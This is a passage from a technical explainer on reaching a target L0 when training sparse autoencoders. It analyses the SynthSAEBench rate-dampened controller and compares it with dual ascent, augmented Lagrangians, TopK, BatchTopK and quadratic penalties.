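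Integral control adds up the error over time. $m$ rises while L0 is above 25 and holds its value while the error is zero, so the controller can settle only at $m = 2$, where L0 is 25. As JuliaHub's *Integral action* explains, engineers add an integral term to remove the steady-state error, the gap that remains once everything has settled. A PI controller combines proportional and integral control, and a PID controller adds a derivative term, which reacts to the error's rate of change.

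The same idea appears in constrained optimisation. If a trainer treats "L0 equals 25" as a constraint on training, λ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily violations of the constraint are penalised. In *SPPID* (2026), which applies PID control to such multipliers, the integral term accumulates violations and drives them to zero, so its gain (the strength of its effect) must be positive.

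Integral control works poorly when L0 responds late to changes in $m$. Suppose the controller doubles $m$ every 2,300 steps, and L0 responds 2,300 steps after each change. After 2,300 steps $m$ has the correct value of 2, but L0 is still 40, so the controller keeps raising $m$. By the time L0 reaches 25, $m$ is 4, and L0 will overshoot by falling much further. The controller then has to lower $m$, but the delay makes it lower $m$ too far, and L0 may oscillate around the target.

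*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) found overshoot in a related problem, training networks on the CIFAR10 image dataset with targets for how sparse the networks should be. Gradient ascent on a multiplier, which amounts to integral control, overshot the targets, and so did versions with momentum. A PI controller reached them with little overshoot, and the experimenters did not have to tune its proportional setting separately for each layer. Its advantage is easiest to see if the rule is written as a change per step, where $e_t$ is the error:

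$$\text{change in the multiplier} = k_i\, e_t + k_p\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The second term is negative when a positive error is shrinking. With $k_i = 0.1$ and $k_p = 2$, an error that falls from 11 to 10 gives a change of $1 - 2 = -1$, so the multiplier decreases even though the output is still above its target.

Some SAE controllers make no such correction. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) averages the sparsity loss over a window of updates, raises λ if the average is above a preset target, lowers it otherwise, and keeps λ within a fixed range. Its sparsity loss is the L1 of the latents, so the rule controls L1 and not L0.

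### The SynthSAEBench controller

The controller of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keeps the base coefficient $\lambda$ fixed and multiplies it by $m$, so the penalty's weight is $\lambda m$. After each training batch, it computes a new $m$ and uses it for the next batch.

It starts by smoothing the measured L0:

$$\bar\ell_t = 0.99\,\bar\ell_{t-1} + 0.01\,\ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the L0 of the current batch and $\bar\ell_t$ is the smoothed value. Each new batch has a weight of 1%, so after a sudden change in L0, the smoothed value takes about 69 steps to move halfway to the new level.

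The second equation estimates how fast L0 is changing, again with smoothing:

$$\dot\ell_t = 0.95\,\dot\ell_{t-1} + 0.05\,(\bar\ell_t - \bar\ell_{t-1})$$

The controller then tests whether L0 is moving towards the target $\ell^*$:

$$(\bar\ell_t - \ell^*)\,\dot\ell_t < 0$$

The product is negative when the error and the rate have opposite signs, as they do when L0 is too high and falling or too low and rising. In those cases the controller cuts its gain $g$ from 1 to 0.01:

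| | L0 falling | L0 rising |
|---|---|---|
| L0 above target | $g = 0.01$ | $g = 1$ |
| L0 below target | $g = 1$ | $g = 0.01$ |

Engineers call this gain scheduling, meaning that how strongly the controller reacts depends on conditions. Here it is meant to prevent overshoot. If L0 is already moving toward the target, further changes to $m$ are likely to push it past the target.

The size of the step comes from the relative error:

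$$\Delta = 0.0003 \cdot g \cdot \tanh\!\left(10\,\left|\frac{\bar\ell_t - \ell^*}{\ell^*}\right|\right)$$

Tanh is nearly proportional to small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones, so $m$ can't change by more than 0.03% in one step. With the scale of 10, a relative error of 10% gives 76% of the maximum step. An L0 of 1,000 early in training therefore raises $m$ hardly any faster than an L0 of 40.

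Finally, the controller multiplies $m$ by $1 + \Delta$ if L0 is above the target and by $1 - \Delta$ if it is below, then clamps the result to between 0.01 and 100.

Taking logarithms shows why this is integral control. Multiplying $m$ by $1 \pm \Delta$ adds approximately $\pm\Delta$ to $\log m$. For small errors, tanh is close to its input, and the steps add up to

$$\log m_T \approx \log m_0 + 0.003 \sum_{t} g_t\, \frac{\bar\ell_t - \ell^*}{\ell^*}$$

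So $\log m$ is a running sum of the relative error, except that errors count for a hundredth as much while L0 is converging, and large errors count for less than their full size. The controller has no proportional term. The rate of change matters only through the test for whether L0 is converging, which is why the paper calls the controller "rate-dampened".

Multiplying works better in practice than adding because useful coefficients differ by orders of magnitude. The L1 coefficients for Gemma-7B in the previous section were around $10^{-5}$, so an additive step of 0.0003 would have been about thirty times the coefficient itself. A multiplicative step of 0.03% changes any coefficient by the same proportion and can never make λ negative.

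### A run with a target of 25

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train each SAE on 200 million samples in batches of 1,024, which makes about 195,000 steps. For a target of 25, the equations give these speeds:

| Smoothed L0 | Step at full gain | Steps to double $m$ at full gain | Steps to double $m$ while converging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.00030 | 2,300 | 231,000 |
| 30 | 0.00029 | 2,400 | 240,000 |
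| 27.5 | 0.00023 | 3,000 | 303,000 |
| 26 | 0.00011 | 6,100 | 608,000 |

At full gain and an L0 of 40, $m$ doubles in a little over 1% of the training run. The step hardly shrinks until L0 is within about 20% of the target, and it is still more than a third of its maximum when L0 is 26.

While L0 is converging, $m$ changes slowly. Even if L0 were too high and falling at every step, $m$ would rise by at most 80% over the entire run. For most purposes $m$ is constant, and L0 moves because the SAE is still adjusting to earlier changes in λ.

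Suppose an SAE's L0 is steady at 40 with $m = 1$ and would settle at 25 with $m = 2$. The controller begins raising $m$ at full gain. Once L0 visibly falls, the gain drops to 0.01 and $m$ stays at, say, 1.3. The SAE adjusts to that value, L0 levels off somewhere in the thirties, and the controller starts raising $m$ again. L0 would probably fall in steps, levelling off before each new increase in $m$.

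Noise in the measured rate seems to get the controller moving again. The test considers only the direction of L0's movement, not its speed, so without noise the gain would stay at 0.01 even as L0 crept from 33 towards a resting level of 32. When L0 is nearly flat, the measured rate is positive on about half of the steps, and on those steps $m$ rises at full gain.

This rough estimate assumes that the per-input L0 has a standard deviation of 8, a figure chosen only for illustration. The average over 1,024 inputs then has a standard deviation of $8/\sqrt{1024} = 0.25$, and after both rounds of smoothing the noise in the rate is about 0.0004 per step. If L0 is really falling by 0.0005 per step, the measured rate has the wrong sign about a tenth of the time. Those steps contribute about ten times as much to $m$ as all the others together. The average update is about 0.00003, so $m$ takes some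 20,000 to 30,000 steps to double, or 10–15% of the run. That is much slower than the 2,300 steps needed at full gain but still leaves plenty of time.

If this reasoning is right, someone who copies the constants but uses much larger batches will get a slower controller, because the rate will be less noisy and the gain will stay low for longer. They would also need to change the value of 0.01.

### Starting the controller, and the end of training

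Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the controller differently for the two types of SAE. For L1 SAEs, they raise the L1 coefficient linearly from zero over the first third of training, about 65,000 steps, before the controller starts adjusting it. They report that dead latents were not a problem in L1 SAEs as long as they used this warm-up.

Keeping the controller off during the warm-up makes sense, although the paper doesn't discuss why. While λ is close to zero, L0 is likely to be far above the target. A running controller would often raise $m$ in response, which would make λ rise much faster than scheduled. By the end of the warm-up, $m$ could be far too large.

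The drawback is that nothing corrects a poor base coefficient for the first third of the run. If the coefficient is too small, L0 is merely too high when the controller starts. If it is too large, L0 may fall below the target during the warm-up and stay there until the controller starts.

JumpReLU SAEs have no warm-up. The penalty starts at 1.0 in the current version of the paper and 0.15 in an earlier one, and the controller adjusts it from the first step. The controller makes the choice of starting value matter less, since at full gain $m$ can change by the factor of 6.7 between the two values in about 6,300 steps, or 3% of the run. Otherwise the training mostly follows Anthropic's recipe, but with encoder biases of zero and initial thresholds of 0.5 instead of 0.1, which reduced the number of dead latents.

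Starting the controller at the beginning of training should be safer with the gain cut than without it. If the untrained SAE has a high L0 that falls quickly as the thresholds adjust, the controller treats this fall as convergence and leaves $m$ almost unchanged. A plain integral controller would keep raising $m$ while L0 fell and would then have to undo the increase.

In the last third of training, the learning rate falls linearly to zero for all the SAEs, so changes in $m$ have less and less effect on L0. The controller's step size does not fall to zero with it. The learning rate averages 5% of its peak over the final 6,500 steps, so together these steps can change the weights about as much as 325 steps at the full rate. In the same period, $m$ could grow sevenfold. An error that remains near the end may therefore change $m$ a lot with little effect on L0.

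For an L1 SAE, the controller is therefore on with the learning rate at its peak only during the middle third, another 65,000 steps. If doubling $m$ takes 20,000 to 30,000 steps, as estimated above, the controller can correct the base coefficient by a factor of about four to ten in that period, so the trainer still needs a reasonable first guess. A new run that uses the final $\lambda m$ as a fixed coefficient may not end at the same L0, because the original SAE may never have settled at that L0.

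### Noise and slow response

With the same assumed spread as before, the smoothing reduces the standard deviation of the measured L0 due to ordinary batch noise from 0.25 to about 0.02. At a target of 25, an error of that size changes $m$ by about two parts in a million per step, so λ should stay nearly constant once the SAE reaches its target.

L0's rate of change needs far more smoothing than L0 itself, which would cause only small random steps in the coefficient even if unsmoothed. If L0 is falling by 0.0005 per step, the difference between two successive batches would have a standard deviation of 0.35, or 700 times the real change. The noise could be worse on a language model than on synthetic data, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text. Unless the trainer shuffles the activations thoroughly, a batch of 1,024 tokens contains less independent information than 1,024 synthetic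 samples.

Smoothing adds a delay of roughly 100 steps, during which $m$ can change by about 3%. The SAE itself probably takes much longer to respond to a change in $m$. Adam, the optimiser that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At their rate of 0.0003, a JumpReLU threshold needs on the order of 2,000 steps to go from 0.5 to 1. The controller takes about as long to double $m$ at full gain, so the overshoot in the earlier example could realistically happen.

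A simple model shows how much the controller depends on the gain cut. Suppose that L0 approaches its new level exponentially after each change in $m$, with a time constant τ, and that doubling $m$ takes L0 from 40 to 25, as above. A 1% rise in $m$ then lowers L0 by about 0.68%. Near the target, the integral rule without a gain cut overshoots whenever τ is longer than about

$$\frac{1}{4 \times 0.003 \times 0.68} \approx 120 \text{ steps}$$

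With τ = 2,000, an L0 that started steady at 1 above the target would fall to about 0.45 below it before rising again. Real SAEs are more complicated, but 120 steps is so short that some form of damping looks necessary.

The gain cut stops $m$ from rising while L0 falls, but it cannot lower $m$ while L0 is still above the target. If $m$ is already far too high when L0 starts to respond, it stays too high until L0 passes the target. The proportional term in a PI controller could start lowering $m$ earlier.

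This matters most when L0 is slow to respond. With the original step penalty, that can last for the first billion tokens, or about 244,000 steps with batches of 4,096 tokens. If L0 stayed flat and half of the steps were at full gain, $m$ would rise from 1 to its upper limit of 100 in about 31,000 steps. Once L0 began to fall, the gain cut would hold $m$ near 100 until L0 crossed the target. Bringing $m$ back to 2 would then take another 13,000 steps at full gain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this delay by building on Anthropic's recipe.

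In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe similar difficulties in a different task, searching for the right L0 while an SAE trains. The effects of a change in L0 show up late and the measurements are noisy, so the search can easily overshoot and oscillate. They recommend starting with an L0 that is too high and lowering it slowly.

### Plateaus and the clamp

On a plateau, where L0 barely depends on λ, an integral controller can do harm even when L0 is almost correct. Suppose the target is 25 and L0 stays at 25.1 whatever the coefficient. The relative error is only 0.4%, but the controller keeps adding it up. With half the steps at full gain, $m$ would roughly double over the last two thirds of training.

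This drift may hardly matter for a JumpReLU SAE as long as λ stays within the plateau. In an L1 SAE, however, a larger λ causes more shrinkage, so reconstruction would get worse with no change in L0. L1 SAEs also seem more prone to plateaus. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, they settle at the true L0 in toy models much more consistently than JumpReLU SAEs do. A trainer could avoid the drift with a dead zone, a small range around the target in which the controller doesn't change $m$, but the published equations don't include one.

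If the target lies beyond the plateau, the controller has to move $m$ across the whole plateau. Crossing one that covers a sixteenfold range of λ takes about 9,000 steps at full gain or 18,000 at half. L0 may then drop quickly at the far edge, while $m$ keeps rising until the smoothed rate turns negative. It is unclear how often this happens outside toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench for targets from 15 to 45, on both sides of the benchmark's true L0 of 34, and mentioned no such difficulty.

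The clamp allows λ to vary by a factor of 10,000. On Gemma-7B, a ninefold change in λ was enough to change L0 thirtyfold, so this range should be ample if the base coefficient is roughly right. If $m$ reaches a limit, either the base coefficient is badly wrong or something else is keeping L0 from changing.

In the second case, more range won't help. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to the open-source library SAELens, recommends a larger bandwidth and possibly a higher initial threshold when the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE with the original penalty has not decreased by the end of training. Both settings affect whether the thresholds receive a useful gradient, and a controller that changes only λ can't adjust either. $m$ is therefore worth logging alongside L0, since a value of 100 or 0.01 is a clear warning.

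Windup can also occur in controllers with limits. If a controller stores the accumulated error separately from its output, the stored sum can keep growing after the output reaches its limit, and the output can't move back until the excess is gone. *SPPID* uses an anti-windup rule for some of its constraints. The SynthSAEBench controller shouldn't need one, because $m$ is itself the stored sum and the clamp applies to it directly, so $m$ starts to move away from the limit as soon as L0 crosses the target.

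### Temporary undershoot

The controller can reach the right final L0 after spending part of the run well below it, and a trainer who checks only the finished SAE would miss the drop. If L0 drops to 15 and stays there for 5,000 steps, with half of those steps at full gain, $m$ falls by about half. When L0 eventually rises again, the gain cut keeps $m$ from changing much, and L0 may pass 25 before it settles.

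The episode may still have harmed the SAE. Some latents may have stopped firing, and L1 SAEs in this benchmark have no auxiliary loss to revive them. There is also evidence that a low L0 early in training can do lasting damage to the latents' directions.

Errors of equal size above and below the target produce steps of equal size, so with a target of 25, an L0 of 15 and an L0 of 35 change the coefficient by the same amount. A trainer who wants L0 to approach the target from above has to arrange this through the starting conditions, for instance with a small base coefficient. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* offers some support for doing so. In automated experiments on SynthSAEBench, Anthropic's Claude found that SAEs which keep a fixed number of latents seemed to turn out better if that number started high and fell linearly to its target. These experiments didn't test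 the controller, though, and the author suspects that many of the gains were specific to this one synthetic dataset.

### How accurately the controller reaches its target

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the controller lets them train SAEs at "precisely matched L0 values", but they do not report how far the final L0 was from the target. They also report no ablations, such as a run without the gain cut or with different constants. The description of their published code has no such results either, though it shows that the controller is part of two SAE classes written for these experiments. Without these classes, SAELens users set the coefficient and warm-up by hand, since the settings that Decode Research lists for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs do not include a target L0.

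Published scores allow an indirect estimate of how much the final L0 varies between runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that JumpReLU SAEs had an explained variance of 0.7951 at a target L0 of 25 and 0.7906 at a target of 20, a difference of about 0.0009 per unit of L0. The standard deviation across five random seeds was 0.0004 at the target of 25. If all of that variation came from differences in L0, the final L0s would have a standard deviation of about half a unit.

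The true figure is probably smaller, because even SAEs that fix L0 directly, and so have no tracking error during training, varied by 0.0003 between seeds. For L1 SAEs, the same calculation gives about 0.03 units at a target of 25 and 0.3 at a target of 20. The controller therefore seems to end at nearly the same L0 each time, at least on this benchmark.

An error common to all five seeds would not affect the spread, so consistent results could still be inaccurate. If every JumpReLU run had stopped at an L0 of 26 instead of 25, the standard deviations would be much the same. Anyone can check the accuracy, because the trained SAEs are public and the benchmark's evaluation code returns their L0. Measuring how much the gain cut helps would require new training runs, which take 15 to 20 minutes each on one H100 GPU.

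## Other ways to reach a target L0

A controller keeps the ordinary sparsity penalty and adjusts its weight during training. You can instead set the number of active latents in the activation function, write the target into the loss, or treat the target as a constraint with its own multiplier. The constraint approach is almost the same as using a controller.

### Fixing the count in the activation function

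A TopK SAE computes a pre-activation for every latent and keeps the $k$ largest:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so every input has $k$ active latents. The loss contains no sparsity penalty, which removes both λ and the shrinkage that L1 causes. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing an SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searching for the latent values that reconstruct the input best. These values were higher on average than the encoder's own in L1 SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs.

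TopK SAEs need much less tuning to reach a target L0. When Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs at L0s of 16, 32 and 64, they only had to set $k$ for the TopK SAEs, but had to find a sparsity coefficient λ for each JumpReLU baseline. The coefficients were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. The same fourfold range of L0 took a fivefold change in λ on GPT-2 Small and a twentyfold change on Gemma 2 2B.

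TopK also has drawbacks. Large TopK SAEs usually need an extra loss term for dead latents, which adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues give this term a weight of about 1/32. TopK also has to compare all of an input's latents with each other, whereas a JumpReLU treats each latent separately. The comparison requires extra communication when the latents are spread over many processors.

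A more basic drawback of TopK is that every input gets the same $k$. Gao and colleagues call this probably suboptimal and say they would rather constrain the average number of active latents. In their SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the two densest latents tracked how late or how early a token came in the text, and fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Both seemed like they should fire more often, and Gao and colleagues suspect that TopK was cutting off their lower values.

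BatchTopK constrains the average instead. For a batch of $B$ inputs, it keeps the $Bk$ largest values in the whole batch. With two inputs and $k = 2$, it keeps four values:

| | Values before selection | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Input B | 6, 2, 1, 0 | 6, 2 | 6 |

BatchTopK gives input A three latents and input B one, while TopK gives each input two, so both methods use four in total. If the latents' directions are perpendicular and their values equal the inputs' components along those directions, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded values. TopK discards 3 and 1 from A and 1 from B, for a squared error of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. BatchTopK discards 1 from A and 2 and 1 from B, for a squared error of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

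TopK and BatchTopK both set λ implicitly. Under a count penalty, a latent in this example should be active if its squared value exceeds λ. TopK's choice for A corresponds to a λ between 9 and 16, and its choice for B to one between 1 and 4, which is why it discards a 3 from A but keeps a 2 in B. BatchTopK's choice corresponds to a single λ between 4 and 9 for both. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the general result that TopK has a separate Lagrange multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

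### From BatchTopK to a fixed threshold

During training, whether a latent is active on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. That would be awkward in use, since the same sentence could activate different latents depending on what was processed with it. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, BatchTopK SAEs therefore switch to a JumpReLU with one global threshold after training. Bussmann and colleagues estimate it by taking the smallest positive value that survives in each batch and averaging over a number of batches:

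$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{f_i(x_b) : f_i(x_b) > 0\}\big]$$

The smallest surviving value in the example is 3. If this minimum averaged 2.8 over many batches, A would still activate three latents and B one, whatever else was in the batch.

After the switch, L0 is only approximately $k$. It would be 3 on text where every input resembled A, and 1 on text where every input resembled B. On text like the training data, L0 should stay close to $k$, because a batch of 4,096 inputs with $k = 32$ keeps 131,072 values and the cutoff will hardly vary between batches. L0 is worth measuring again on very different text.

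*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes another conversion, which gives each latent its own threshold, chosen to match how often the latent fired during training. These thresholds should be close together, because the same cutoff applied to every latent in each batch. They would not substitute for thresholds that training adjusts separately.

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs generally reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with the same $k$. BatchTopK SAEs also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU SAEs on both language models. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the JumpReLU SAEs degraded the language model's predictions less at L0s of 32 and 64.

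### Writing the target into the loss

A trainer who wants separate thresholds can keep the JumpReLU and change the penalty. *Jumping Ahead* already proposed a loss with a target L0 in 2024:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{\ell^*} - 1\right)^2$$

where $\ell^*$ is the target. The straight-through estimate that trains the thresholds under an ordinary count penalty works here too.

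To see what the new penalty does, treat L0 as a single number $\ell$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{d\ell}\,\lambda\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell^*} - 1\right)^2 = \frac{2\lambda}{\ell^*}\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell^*} - 1\right)$$

The derivative of an ordinary count penalty, $\lambda\ell$, is λ, so the expression on the right acts as a sparsity coefficient that changes with L0. For a target of 40 and λ = 1, it is 0.05 at an L0 of 80, 0.005 at 44, zero at 40 and −0.005 at 36. Below the target the coefficient is negative, so the penalty falls as the SAE activates more latents.

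At the target the weight is zero, so nothing there opposes the reconstruction error, which nearly always falls when one more latent becomes active. L0 settles a little higher, where the two balance. Suppose that one more active latent would remove 0.001 of squared error. The weight has to equal 0.001, so

$$\frac{2}{40}\left(\frac{\ell}{40} - 1\right) = 0.001$$

which gives an L0 of 40.8, or 2% too high. With λ = 0.1, the gap would be nearly 20%. This is the steady-state gap of proportional control, which a larger λ narrows but doesn't close.

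The trainer still has to choose λ, but a poor choice matters much less than with an ordinary penalty. The 0.001 in the example is also the coefficient a count penalty would need to hold L0 at that level. If it were actually 0.002, L0 would settle at 41.6 instead of 40.8. For the L1 SAEs on Gemma-7B's attention outputs, a twofold change in λ changed L0 roughly threefold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried the target loss with λ = 1 on the layer 20 residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. The trained SAEs had L0s close to their targets, though the paper shows this only in a plot. Their reconstructions were about as good as those of SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty at similar L0s. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also fixed λ at 1 in a much larger project, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with target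 L0s of 80 and 160, using the same settings at every layer. They plot their results against the target L0, so it is unclear how closely the SAEs matched it.

A very large λ may kill useful latents early in training. If 4,000 latents fire at the start and the target is 40, the weight at λ = 1 is about 5, or 5,000 times the 0.001 in the example. Reconstruction then has almost no influence on which thresholds rise. A warm-up reduces this risk, and He and colleagues use one that lasts 2,000 steps.

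### The loss in Gemma Scope 2

The SAEs of Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, use a differently scaled version of the same penalty:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{\ell^*}\,\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - \ell^*\big)^2$$

Its derivative is $4\lambda(\ell/\ell^* - 1)$, so for a given benefit per latent, the relative gap between L0 and its target no longer depends on the target. McDougall and colleagues say the factor $2/\ell^*$ makes the gradient roughly match that of the ordinary count penalty when L0 is twice the target, but the printed formula gives $4\lambda$ there, four times as much. A factor of $1/(2\ell^*)$ would give exactly λ, so the 2 may be in the wrong place. Anyone who copies the loss needs to know which version their λ was tuned for.

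Both formulas square the error of each input separately, so they penalize an SAE even when its average L0 is exactly on target, if some inputs activate more latents than others. This happens because the average of the squared errors equals the squared error of the average plus the variance in the number of active latents across inputs.

In the two-input batch with a target of 2, the penalty for each input is λ times the squared difference between its latent count and 2. Suppose training could choose the latents freely for each input. For any λ between 1 and 9, the total loss is lowest with three latents for A and two for B, which gives an L0 of 2.5, above the target. For a larger λ, it is lowest with two latents each, which meets the target and matches TopK's choice. BatchTopK's choice of three and one is never the best under this penalty, even though its L0 is exactly 2.

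A real SAE shares its thresholds across all inputs, so it can't equalise the counts this easily, but the variance term still pushes it in that direction. The term may also lower L0 somewhat, because inputs with many active latents probably have more latents close to their thresholds, and these inputs push the thresholds up. Averaging the count over the batch before squaring avoids both effects. In the example, three latents and one would then be the best choice for any λ above 8.

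Gemma Scope 2 adds a second penalty for latents that fire very often. The straight-through estimate can give a gradient for each latent's firing rate, as it does for L0. McDougall and colleagues describe this penalty but give no formula. An aggressive version eliminated every latent with a firing rate above 10%. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the released SAEs were trained with both penalties.

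When L0 is held near a target, suppressing dense latents lets other latents fire more often. Whether this helps depends on what the autoencoder is used for. McDougall and colleagues found that latents with high firing rates were slightly less interpretable, but dense latents also seem to reflect something real in the model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had suspected that penalizing dense latents would worsen reconstruction at a given L0.

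The Gemma Scope 2 technical paper lists target L0s such as 10, 50 and 150 but has no table of final L0s, and the announcement gives ranges instead of exact values. It is hard to tell from these documents how close the SAEs came to their targets. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* refers to a configuration file that records the L0 of each SAE, so anyone could compare these values with the targets.

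A target L0 in the loss is easy to change during training. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs that cover several layers at once, starting from the latents of already trained single-layer SAEs. Together, these latents had a higher L0 than the researchers wanted, so they set the initial target near that L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps, which kept training stable.

### L0 as a constraint

The remaining approach is to minimise the reconstruction error subject to the condition that L0 is at most $\ell^*$. The standard tool is the Lagrangian, which adds the violation of the condition to the loss with a multiplier λ:

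$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2\big] + \lambda\,(L_0 - \ell^*)$$

Training lowers this expression with respect to the SAE's parameters and raises it with respect to λ. The second half is called dual ascent. The derivative with respect to λ is just $L_0 - \ell^*$, so each step is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \ell^*)\big)$$

where η is a step size. With η = 10⁻⁶, an L0 of 50 and a target of 40, λ rises by 10⁻⁵ per step and reaches 0.001 after 100 steps.

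As long as λ stays above zero, these steps add up to

$$\lambda_T = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_t (\ell_t - \ell^*)$$

which is integral control. The resemblance is exact, and it is well known in control theory: *Continuous-time Proportional-Integral Distributed Optimization for Networked Systems* (2013) shows that a related method, dual decomposition, corresponds exactly to adding an integral term. For the SAE itself nothing changes from an ordinary count penalty, because the term $-\lambda\ell^*$ does not depend on its parameters.

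The main differences between the SynthSAEBench controller and plain dual ascent are that the controller adds to the logarithm of the multiplier λ, limits the size of each step, and cuts its gain while L0 converges. Plain dual ascent updates λ directly, so when the scale of the activations changes, it needs a new η as well as a new λ.

The controller can also adjust an L1 or tanh coefficient according to the error in L0. This isn't strictly dual ascent, because the penalised quantity differs from the constrained one, but the feedback works the same way.

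Most of the evidence on L0 constraints concerns network weights rather than activations. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with gates that switch groups of weights on or off, and constrained the share of active gates. With an ordinary penalty on a ResNet18, more than 80% of the gates stayed active as the penalty coefficient increased by several orders of magnitude, and then the share dropped suddenly to below 40%. With the constraint, the networks reliably reached targets over a wide range, including the levels the penalty had skipped.

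Like other forms of integral control, dual ascent tends to overshoot. Gallego-Posada and colleagues addressed this by resetting λ to zero whenever the constraint was satisfied. This suits a network that can satisfy the constraint without a penalty, but an SAE almost always needs one to keep its L0 down. If an SAE were at its target L0, the L0 measured on each batch would fall below the target about half the time, and λ would be reset to zero each time.

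*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* criticises the resets on similar grounds. Its PI controller smooths the error in the proportional term and depends on a larger multiplier reducing the violation. This usually holds for SAEs, but dead latents can reverse the relationship, as they did in one pair of runs on Gemma-7B. A controller would then push λ in the wrong direction.

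Combining a constraint with a quadratic penalty gives another route to PI control. The result is called an augmented Lagrangian, and its effective weight on L0 is

$$\lambda_t + \rho\,(\ell - \ell^*)$$

The multiplier term is the accumulated error, and the quadratic penalty adds a term proportional to the current error. The penalty term responds immediately when L0 misses its target, and the multiplier removes the gap between L0 and the target that the penalty alone would leave.

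A small public set of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 4 E2B uses this approach with a target L0 of 500. The first three layers ended at 493, 518 and 493. The next layer ended at 11,375 with about 40% of its latents dead, and the five after that ended between 806 and 1,151. In five of these six misses, λ finished at exactly 0.005, which looks like an upper limit. If so, λ could not rise further, however large the accumulated error. Training also stopped early at every layer except the one with the worst miss, so some of the SAEs may not have settled. These figures suggest that at least the limits on λ needed tuning for each layer, although the developer presents the method as needing no such tuning.

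### How the methods compare with a controller

| Method | Accuracy of L0 | Thresholds | Settings besides the target | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Exact on every input | A new one for each input | Auxiliary loss | Too many latents on simple inputs, too few on complex ones |
| BatchTopK | Exact on average in training, approximate in use | One for all latents | Auxiliary loss | L0 shifts on unfamiliar text |
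| Quadratic penalty | Usually slightly above target | One per latent | λ, warm-up, bandwidth | Large λ overrides reconstruction |
| Dual ascent | Exact if L0 settles | One per latent | Step size, starting λ, bandwidth | Overshoot and oscillation |
| SynthSAEBench controller | Exact if L0 settles | One per latent in JumpReLU SAEs | Base λ and about seven constants | Slow correction, drift on plateaus |

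Dual ascent and the controller can remove the whole error only if L0 responds before the learning rate gets too low. A quadratic penalty doesn't accumulate error, so it avoids the overshoot that accumulated error causes, but it leaves a small permanent gap between L0 and its target.

The methods also differ in which L0s they can hold. Suppose the lowest possible reconstruction errors at L0s of 20, 30 and 40 are 10, 9 and 4. With a count penalty of λ per active latent, an L0 of 30 beats 20 only if λ is below 0.1, and beats 40 only if λ is above 0.5, so no λ makes 30 the best choice. A controller or plain dual ascent would move λ back and forth while L0 jumped between 20 and 40. A strong enough quadratic penalty can hold 30, and so can TopK. Gallego-Posada and colleagues warn that neural networks in general can have such unreachable levels. They are probably less common in SAEs, because average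 L0 depends on many latents, each of which can change its firing rate a little.

BatchTopK is the easiest choice for someone who only wants to train SAEs with equal L0s, since it has no λ to find and no feedback loop that could go wrong. The main reason to use another method is to give each latent its own threshold, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit for the better performance of JumpReLU SAEs at high L0. Among these methods, a quadratic penalty takes the least work, and missing the target by a few percent will rarely matter when the right L0 is uncertain. A controller is more useful for experiments that need closely matched L0s, and for L1 SAEs, where the quadratic penalty doesn't work because a ReLU has no threshold to train.

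## Reconstruction and feature recovery at different L0 values

The L0 of an SAE affects how well it reconstructs activations and how well its latents match features. Researchers can always measure reconstruction, but they can measure the match to features directly only on synthetic data. The SAEs that reconstruct best there often don't recover features best, and the L0 that looks best depends on the measure.

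### The sparsity–reconstruction curve

Suppose an activation has components of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 along the perpendicular directions of four latents, so its squared length is 21.25. An SAE that uses only the largest component leaves a squared error of 5.25, or 25% of the total. Using two latents leaves 6%, and using three leaves 1%. An extra latent can't make the best possible reconstruction worse, because its value can be zero. But each added latent reduces the error by less than the one before, because the largest components are used first.

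A sparsity–reconstruction curve plots reconstruction quality against L0 for a series of SAEs. Trained SAEs usually follow the same pattern as the example, but some don't, because an encoder may choose poor latents or a run may end with many dead ones. For L1 SAEs, the curve also reflects shrinkage, since a higher L0 comes with a smaller penalty and therefore less shrinkage. On SynthSAEBench, raising L0 from 20 to 25 increased explained variance by 1.5 percentage points for L1 SAEs, but by only 0.3 for BatchTopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty.

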